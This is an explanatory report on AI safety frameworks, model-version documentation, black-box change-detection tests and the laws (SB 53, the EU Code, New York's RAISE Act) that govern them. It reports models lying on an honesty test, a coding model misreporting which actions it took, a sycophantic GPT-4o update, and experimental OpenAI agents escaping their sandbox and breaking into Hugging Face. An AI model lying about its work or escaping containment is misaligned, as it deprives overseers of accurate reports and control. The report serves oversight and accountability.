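xAI had published the kind of limit that OpenAI's framework lacks. Its framework of August 2025 used MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it believes when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. According to The Midas Project, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on this test. A limit of 50% is generous, but anyone with the score can check whether a model meets it.

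One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. This argument has some merit, because a programmer using a coding assistant will rarely ask the kind of question in MASK. But xAI presumably knew when it published the framework that it would soon release a coding model, and it could have limited the rule to general-purpose chatbots. Because xAI announced the exemption only after a model had failed, outsiders cannot know which other models it would exempt.

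The Midas Project also argued that the exemption covers the riskier kind of use. xAI set the limit to reduce the danger of losing control of a model, and this danger is arguably greater when a model acts on a computer than when it chats. A coding model that lies about whether its program works, or about which files it changed, can do damage before anyone notices. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its own actions in this way.

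xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. The Midas Project calls this figure an "honesty rate", but the limit counts lies, so the score can fall just below the limit only if it counts lies too. On that basis, the model complied. The margin is too small to mean much, however. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that lies exactly half the time would usually score somewhere between 47% and 53% by chance. A company can also train a model until it just passes a known test, without making it much more honest elsewhere. A score this close to the limit doesn't show that xAI did so, but it is a reason to want a second test of honesty that xAI had not used in training.

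Nobody outside xAI could do much about either release beyond publishing the score beside the limit. SB 53 was not yet in force when Grok Code Fast 1 came out, and xAI's promise at Seoul to follow its framework was not legally binding.

### Which limits held?

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity had the clearest effect of any published limit in these cases. It led the company to pause work on Astra, pay for more monitoring and keep the strongest hacking abilities from most customers. It is unclear how much of this the threshold would have achieved alone, because OpenAI applied it a few weeks after its own models had broken into another company, when it had good reasons to slow down regardless of its framework.

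OpenAI and xAI avoided the other two limits by interpreting them narrowly. OpenAI read a condition into its clause on misalignment, and xAI excluded coding models from its limit on lying. Better drafting might have prevented OpenAI's interpretation, but xAI's rule was already about as precise as a rule can be. Its numerical limit made xAI's departure obvious within a week but did not prevent it. OpenAI applied the Critical threshold strictly, even though it contains loose terms such as "many" and "hardened". Precise wording helps outsiders detect a breach, but in all of these cases the company alone decided whether its rule covered the model.

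That also limits how much confidence the Astra case can give. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework that contains both the Critical threshold and the clause on rivals' releases. If OpenAI keeps the duty to halt but again leaves the Critical standard unspecified, outsiders will know that it must stop at some point but not what it must do before resuming.

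## Which version of a model do its safety documents describe?

When xAI's coding model exceeded the company's limit on lying, outsiders knew which model had failed. Often they don't know which version a test result describes, because developers publish results under a product name, and one name can cover many versions of a model, only some of which the developer has tested.

### What model cards were for

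In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers attach a short document, called a model card, to each trained model, so that a buyer could learn what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. Most models then did one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. The top of the card listed details including the model's date and version, and one of the two sample cards covered two versions of a detector for toxic comments.

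Developers now use model cards, and longer system cards that also cover the product around a model, to argue that a model is safe enough to release. These documents have also become evidence of compliance. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, and that this report can go in the system card. The documents have grown accordingly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has sections on independent testing, monitoring after launch and whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests.

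A regulator has to establish whether the model people used on a particular day was the one the developer tested, and current model cards can make that difficult. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the card for the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for the training data, known limitations, and risks and mitigations. It gives routine content-safety results only as differences from Gemini 3 Pro, but a footnote names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison for one row. Google also warns that it has improved these tests, so readers can't directly compare the results with those in earlier cards. They therefore can't add up the differences to find out how far Gemini's behaviour has changed over three or four models.

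### From checkpoint to update

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Larch, the hypothetical developer, tested its March checkpoint but released the April one, so its model card would describe a model it never released. Real developers also test more than one copy. Google DeepMind's safety framework allows capability tests on "various candidates of a model version", which is sensible if the company records which candidate it released.

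Larch's staff start using the model before the public does, and they may use a different version. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request and keep for internal research. Staff may also let a model run code on company servers or start training runs. If Larch tests how often the public version refuses dangerous requests, an overseer learns nothing from the result about the helpful-only version.

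Next, Larch gives selected customers access, perhaps with fewer restrictions than the public will get. Anthropic sells one underlying model in this way under two names, according to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is on general sale, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A test of what the underlying model can do with its safeguards off applies to both, but a test of how well Fable's safeguards resist attack applies only to Fable. To use either result, an overseer must know which model the developer tested and which safeguards were on.

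A model's system card may not exist yet when the model is publicly released. Fortune reported that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research weeks after launching the product. The released model may also differ from the tested one if the developer has quantised it, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run.

A model can change after release, sometimes without anyone intending it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from 2025. xAI's Grok had three incidents on the social network X after rogue employees or bad updates altered its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company found them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's model card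 was as accurate as before, but many users were getting something worse than the model it described.

OpenAI's tests missed a more serious change in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

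By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, all under the same name. The model's system card dated from August 2024. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Stricter rules about dangerous capabilities would probably not have helped, since the update made the model more flattering but not much more capable. An overseer could have compared the new version's behaviour with the old one's, but would first have needed to know that there was a new version.

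### The Deep Think update

In February 2026 Google and its critics disagreed about whether a product was running on a new model. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini uses much more computing power before answering a question. On 12 February Google released an update called Gemini 3 Deep Think. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%.

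In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind promised a further risk assessment for improvements like this, where a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It explained that a material change could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which accompanied the February update, contained only benchmark scores and a description of how the company obtained them.

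The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its initial statement, then said that the framework did not strictly require new tests but that it had run some and would share them shortly.

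A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this model since 12 February, and that the public had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

Google's own publications strongly support the inference. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, published the day the new model was released, describes the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. A later product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, lists the 84.6% score under the new model's name. If the inference is right, Google's first reply was wrong. The card dates the results only to February 2026 and doesn't identify the checkpoint, so outsiders can still only infer that the copy people used on 12 February was identical to the one Google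 tested for the card.

While people still thought that only the mode had changed, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google. Brown argued that a model's ability depends on how much computing power it uses for each answer, and that the release added little danger because anyone could already have built a system around an existing model that used more computing power than Deep Think did. On this view, developers should test each model once with a large budget, such as $1,000 a problem, and needn't repeat the tests whenever they sell a more expensive mode. Mowshowitz replied that building such a system takes skill, and that a company that does the work for its customers gives them a real increase in capability.

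Brown's proposal is good for future tests, but it turned out not to fit this release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the new model scored 77.1% on the puzzles without Deep Think. So 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the February update appear to have come from the new model, and only 7.5 from Deep Think.

The week's delay probably did no direct harm. In its card, Google reports a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think mode, in which the model reached none of the framework's critical capability levels. In cybersecurity it passed the alert threshold, an earlier warning level, as Gemini 3 Pro had. But the old evaluations did not describe the new model well. On a set of AI research tasks, the new model averaged 1.27 times the human baseline, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no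 earlier model had solved consistently. These tests measure a model's ability to work out details of its own circumstances.

The framework commits Google to assess a materially better version, but not to publish the assessment. Google therefore kept its promise if it finished these tests before 12 February, even though it argued that the promise did not apply. If it finished later, the public was using a materially better model before Google had reassessed it. The spokesperson's phrase "safe to launch" suggests that the tests came first, but outsiders have no date to check.

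Google had handled an earlier version of Deep Think better. It published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on 1 August 2025, and The Decoder reported that the card described a comprehensive safety review under the company's Frontier Safety Framework. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels to the framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. These trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level.

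### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders can check whether a model has changed, without seeing its weights, by comparing answers collected at different times. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question produces a range of answers, and almost any change to the model alters how often each one appears. An overseer who saved a batch of answers in January can ask the same questions again in April and calculate whether both batches could plausibly have come from the same model.

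Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, published a test of this kind. To compare two dates, an overseer would use it like this:

1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and told the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt on each date, stopping each answer at 50 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
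3. Compare the answers to each prompt in pairs, and count the positions where both have the same token. "The cat sat" and "the dog sat" match in two positions.
4. Calculate the difference between the batches: average similarity within January + average similarity within April − 2 × average similarity between January and April. If the model has not changed, the result should be close to zero.
5. Find out how large a difference chance could produce. Mix the answers to each prompt together, deal them at random into two new batches and repeat step 4. Do this many times. If the real difference is among the largest 5%, conclude that the model has changed.

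In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues replaced the shuffling in step 5 with fresh samples from the original model, which can make the test more sensitive. An overseer comparing January's answers with April's has to shuffle, because by April it can no longer collect new January answers.

For example, suppose an overseer asks a model five times in January to name the colour of the sea, and it answers "blue" four times and "green" once. In April it answers "grey" four times and "green" once. Within each batch, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the average similarity is 0.6. Between the batches, only the two "green" answers match, which is 1 pair out of 25, or 0.04. The difference between the batches is therefore 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.04 = 1.12. Only 4 of the 252 ways to split the ten answers into two batches of five (1.6%) produce a difference this large, so the overseer concludes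 that the model has changed.

With one fewer "blue" and one fewer "grey", the same calculation gives 4 ways out of 70, or 5.7%. The overseer could not rule out chance, so a sample this small can miss a real change.

The 5% cut-off also means that the test will wrongly report a change about one time in twenty when nothing has changed. To measure how often it catches real changes, Gao and colleagues altered models through quantisation and through watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's output. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, but it was much worse at detecting the mildest form of quantisation.

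The test did well at detecting further training. Gao and colleagues trained a small model from Meta's openly available Llama family on computer code for as few as 42 steps. The test still detected the change more than half the time, although its prompts had nothing to do with code. An overseer can therefore use it without first guessing which behaviour a developer has altered.

Gao and colleagues then tried the test on companies that sell access to Llama models. In the summer of 2024 they checked 31 services for less than $1 each, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If all 31 had used faithful copies of those weights, the test would have flagged one or two by mistake.

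### Newer tests

Researchers have since made such tests cheaper and harder to evade. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored commercial services over time, using the probabilities that some of them return for each token. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 services from 7 providers. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

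Many services don't reveal these probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that needs only the answers. It uses prompts for which two words are almost exactly equally likely to come first in a model's answer. With the randomness turned down as far as possible, a model gives the same first word every time to most prompts, but on these it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the words still appears. To find such prompts, they send many random ones three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones, and they tried it on 131 services.

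*AgentProv* (2026) adapts Gao and colleagues' statistic for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It compares how often an agent chooses each tool instead of comparing text. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) proposes a test for relays, which are intermediaries that pass requests on to another company's model.

A provider can make a change to its model harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a company that uses a cheaper model for only some requests, or that recognises an auditor's questions and answers them with the genuine model. Auditors can disguise their questions as ordinary traffic, but they need to ask more of them to catch an occasional substitution. Ordinary benchmarks are poor at detecting small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a slightly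 lower score could also come from a different randomness setting, which companies don't always disclose.

### What a detected change means

An overseer cannot tell from any of these tests whether a change matters. A new system prompt, a hardware fault and a more dangerous model can all set off the same alarm, and a large difference in wording may have no bearing on safety. Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 93% chance of producing at least one in a year, even if the model never changed, so a continuous monitor needs a much stricter cut-off. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sets its cut-off at 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

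Matching answers in January and April suggest that the model stayed the same between those dates, but they don't establish for an overseer that either version was the one the developer tested for its card. With openly available models, an auditor can run the published weights and compare the answers. With a closed model, the developer would have to save answers from the tested version and give them to an overseer.

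For example, anyone who had saved Deep Think's answers in the week of 12 February could have compared them a week later with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. A close match would have been further evidence that the two were the same. Most outsiders would have needed a subscription to Google's app to collect the answers, because Google gave API access only to selected researchers and companies. An alarm on 12 February would have added no information, because Google had already announced an update and the alarm could not have distinguished a new model from a better mode.

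### How much developers disclose

An overseer who detects a change then needs documents that describe the product before and after it. For AI agents, these often don't exist. The AI Agent Index, a project led from the University of Cambridge, examined 30 prominent agents using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 and no third-party testing data for 23.

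Almost all the agents outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which do have cards. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions, which a card for the underlying model may not cover. Agents that operate a web browser had the most missing information, with 64% of their safety-related entries blank, compared with 43% for chat agents. The browser agents were also among the most autonomous. A blank entry means the researchers found nothing public. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders can't use unpublished results as a baseline.

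The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan and colleagues, scores the companies that make the underlying models on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models after release.

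The fall in the average score is an unreliable measure of growing secrecy. Wan and colleagues added questions about subjects such as monitoring in the 2025 edition and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Harder questions and less forthcoming companies would both have lowered the average even if no company had changed its behaviour.

### Before whose use?

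Both indexes and all the statistical tests cover products that outsiders can use. While a model is available only to its developer's staff, outsiders can't collect its answers and usually have no model card to read.

A company may use a model for real work internally before releasing it to the public. Kwon and Casper argue that this internal deployment upsets the order that developers and governments often imply when they speak of "pre-deployment" testing, in which a company finishes a model, tests it and then lets people use it. As evidence that internal use can be substantial, they cite a report by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI had written about 90% of the company's internal code. A test that ends the day before a public launch is pre-deployment for customers, but staff may have been relying on the model for months. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during this period of internal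 use, before any public release.

Internal deployment may not begin on a particular day. A researcher tries a new model, a team comes to depend on it, and someone connects it to the company's code. No one has to approve a launch, so there is no obvious moment to require a test.

The model may also change faster inside the company than it would outside, because it does not yet have customers who want it to behave predictably. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, although the company could honestly have judged each adjustment too small to report. Staff can also make several variants of one tested model and develop each separately.

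SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper object that regulators cannot check these summaries against the underlying results, and that each developer sets its own criteria for when a changed model needs a new disclosure.

Requiring every test before any internal use could slow harmless research, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge. It could also delay staff use, which is one of the ways developers find problems, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. As a more modest step, developers could state in each card when staff first used the model for real work, when each test ended and which checkpoint it covered. Overseers could then see how long a model had been in use before anyone tested it.

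## What does the law hold fixed, and has it been enforced?

California and the European Union now give legal weight to the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Neither dictates where a developer sets its capability thresholds or forbids it to loosen them. They mostly regulate how a developer records and reports its changes, so an overseer can learn that a developer has weakened a promise but cannot prevent it. Some state attorneys general have instead sued OpenAI over its past public statements, using consumer-protection laws much older than any safety framework.

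### California's SB 53

SB 53 places its main duties on large developers, those that train a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident involving a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage.

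The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the company's internal use of its models. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so it could comply by describing thresholds that hardly any model would reach. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), companies can fill in these requirements as they establish best practices.

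Once a developer has published its framework, however, the law requires the developer to follow it. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, had put its January promise in an SB 53 framework and then released the model without calling in the experts, California could have sought a penalty without proving that anyone was harmed.

Larch could still change the promise. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Act does not define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so Larch would be the first to judge whether replacing "will not release until" with "will consider" was material. It would not have to list its changes or keep the old version online.

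Suppose Larch weakens the promise on 1 February and releases the model on 10 February. It could wait until 3 March to publish the new text. SB 53 does not specify when a modification takes effect, so it is unclear whether the January promise would still bind Larch on 10 February.

The Act also requires a large developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps the developer took to follow its framework. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A public release therefore counts as deployment even if the developer calls it experimental, which would have settled part of the argument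 over Gemini 2.5 Pro if the Act had been in force in March 2025.

It is harder to tell when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model is "substantially modified". If Larch counts only the change since its last update, many small updates might never require a report. The same rule determines whether Google owed the public a report on the day it updated Deep Think in February 2026. It did if the update ran on a new frontier model, but if the update was a minor modification, the existing documents were enough.

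The definition of a frontier model could also become outdated. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, those models could fall below the definition's threshold. Developers can't avoid the threshold by dividing training into stages, because the definition counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition.

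Finally, SB 53 bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, how they manage that risk, or whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not cover good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

That exception protects only statements. When The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". If a court found OpenAI's reading of its misalignment clause wrong but reasonable, the company would not be liable for that statement. It could still be liable for failing to follow its framework, because the Act contains no good-faith exception for that.

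Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The Midas Project argues that this does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion when the group wrote. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat a forbidden release as one violation or as several.

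The Attorney General also has to find out about a violation first. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

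Large developers send their summaries of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state's public records law does not cover these summaries, so public monitors can't use them to check what a company says elsewhere.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code is voluntary but the AI Act is binding, so a developer that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

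The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a fuller record of changes than SB 53 does. A signatory must assess its framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think that it is not following the framework or that the framework is no longer adequate. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text.

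If Larch had signed the Code, the AI Office would have received the weakened promise by 8 February, two days before the release, even if Larch had left the change out of its changelog. The public is less able to see such changes, because the Code lets signatories publish summaries of their frameworks with sensitive details removed.

A signatory also sends the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the EU market, although it can sometimes send an interim report first. The full report explains why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is a useful baseline because the developer states in advance what would count against its decision. If something later undermines the explanation, the developer must update the report. It must also update the reports on its most capable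 models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

The Code does let a developer judge a new model by comparison with an older one. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer", the developer can skip some of the usual work, such as bringing in independent evaluators. For each risk, it has to show three things:

- It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
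- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards or the tools they can use, is likely to increase the risk.

The older model, which the Code calls the safe reference model, must either have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025.

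This makes it harder for risk to build up through small steps. Suppose Larch fully assesses model A, then excuses model B from some of the work because B is similarly safe. Since B hasn't gone through the full assessment, Larch must compare model C with A rather than B. If B was slightly riskier than A in a way the benchmarks missed, B's level of risk at least doesn't become the standard for C.

The comparison is weaker if Larch chooses a model from before July 2025, because that model may never have been assessed as thoroughly as the Code requires. Larch also chooses the benchmarks, and the Code allows light ones. An overseer at the AI Office should therefore ask which reference model a developer used and whether the benchmarks are still hard enough to distinguish between models.

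The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The fine would be for breaching the AI Act, because the Code is not binding. The Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026, only four months before the start of December, so outsiders have little evidence of how the AI Office will use the documents it receives.

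### New York and the threat of federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As The Midas Project notes, it too requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The legislature's original bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given courts a standard that the developer had not written. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53, and the ban was removed.

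The amended law is tougher than California's in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

| Regime | What it fixes | What the developer can change |
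|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Duty to follow a published framework, 30 days to publish and justify material changes, ban on misleading statements | Thresholds, safeguards and the test for a "substantially modified" model |
| EU Code | Yearly reviews, dated versions with changelogs, five business days to notify the AI Office, fully assessed or pre-Code reference models | Risk levels, tests and safeguards, if it can justify them to the AI Office |
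| RAISE Act | Duty to follow a published framework, 72 hours to report incidents | Thresholds and safeguards |

Congress could override the state laws, a step known as pre-emption. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta joined a coalition of 36 attorneys general opposing a plan to put pre-emption into a defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left pre-emption out of that bill. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

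The White House asked Congress for pre-emption again on 20 March 2026. According to The Midas Project, the White House's recommendations did not include a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. If Congress adopted them in that form, a developer's promise would again be voluntary in the United States, and an overseer would have to rely on laws against deception.

In November 2026, California was still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), listed how detailed frameworks must be as one of the choices the state had to make. The level of detail matters for baselines because a regulator can't show that a developer has breached a framework that contains only general aims. The report also noted that SB 53 had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so California's decisions may affect what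 developers write elsewhere.

### One framework for the public and another for the regulator

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its RSP, to comply with the law. OpenAI did something similar on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both SB 53 and the EU Code. Each company therefore has one document for regulators and another that most people mean when they talk about its safety policy.

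The Midas Project calls Anthropic's compliance document "significantly thinner" than the RSP. The document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The group concludes that Anthropic is legally bound only by vague commitments, not by its detailed ones. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the document, because it was, in the group's view, "designed to be easy to pass".

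The companies say the second document lets them keep a policy that goes further than the law. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices "beyond current legal requirements". The new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and reflect what it considers best practice, even where this differs from what regulators require.

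There is a reasonable case for this. If a company risks a penalty for every departure from its published text, its lawyers will want the text to include only what the company is sure to do. Anthropic might have responded to SB 53 by removing its more ambitious goals from the RSP, which would have left the public less to compare its conduct with. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued more generally that SB 53 benefits from not being prescriptive because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

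But the arrangement lets a company gain public trust from one document while accepting legal responsibility only for the other. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. If the law covered only the compliance framework, the most important change to Anthropic's safety policy did not trigger the duty to justify material modifications. Anthropic did publish its reasons, but another company could have used the same arrangement to avoid giving any.

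A court might not accept that a company can separate the documents this way. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which is a fair description of both the RSP and the Preparedness Framework. The Attorney General could argue that both documents count as frameworks, whatever the companies call them. The companies could reply that the Act requires one framework, covering ten listed subjects, and that they have identified which document that is.

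Even if the companies are right about that, SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers what they say in any document about managing catastrophic risk. If Anthropic wrote in the RSP that it was running a particular test when it was not, it could be liable. The ban would be much less useful against a sincere statement of what Anthropic planned to do next year.

The two-document arrangement also makes old versions harder to consult. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three of its four compliance frameworks, so the public can no longer read the text that bound the company for part of 2026. To determine whether Anthropic broke the law in March, for example, the Attorney General would need the framework in force that month, and could demand a copy. SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted information for five years but has no similar rule for replaced versions.

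### Why California sued under older laws

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. But California said the attack did not meet the Act's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The Act's definitions explain why. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines using the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, which a model can do without deceiving anyone.

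State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Bonta opened an investigation, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Attorney General's office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

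The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It suits a case like this because the state can compare what OpenAI told the public about its testing with what OpenAI was doing at the time, without having to show that OpenAI broke a rule in its safety framework.

The state alleges that OpenAI assured people it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, according to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. No court had ruled on these allegations by early December.

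OpenAI has conceded some of the underlying facts. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it acknowledged in a report on 26 August that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI said that the attack had not affected its customers' data or its products, and that it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. By acknowledging these facts, OpenAI did not concede that it had misled anyone or that it knew its safeguards were inadequate.

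The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI left out about two-thirds of them. But the figures may count different things, since a company could reasonably distinguish an agent that briefly left a test environment from one that attacked somebody else's website. A court would need the list of incidents behind each figure to decide whether the public figure was misleading.

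The state says it can't get that list. In the complaint, Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. The office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Subpoenas are among the strongest powers an external overseer has, so this dispute will help show whether a regulator can reconstruct a baseline that a developer never published. A judge can order OpenAI to produce more, but this takes time.

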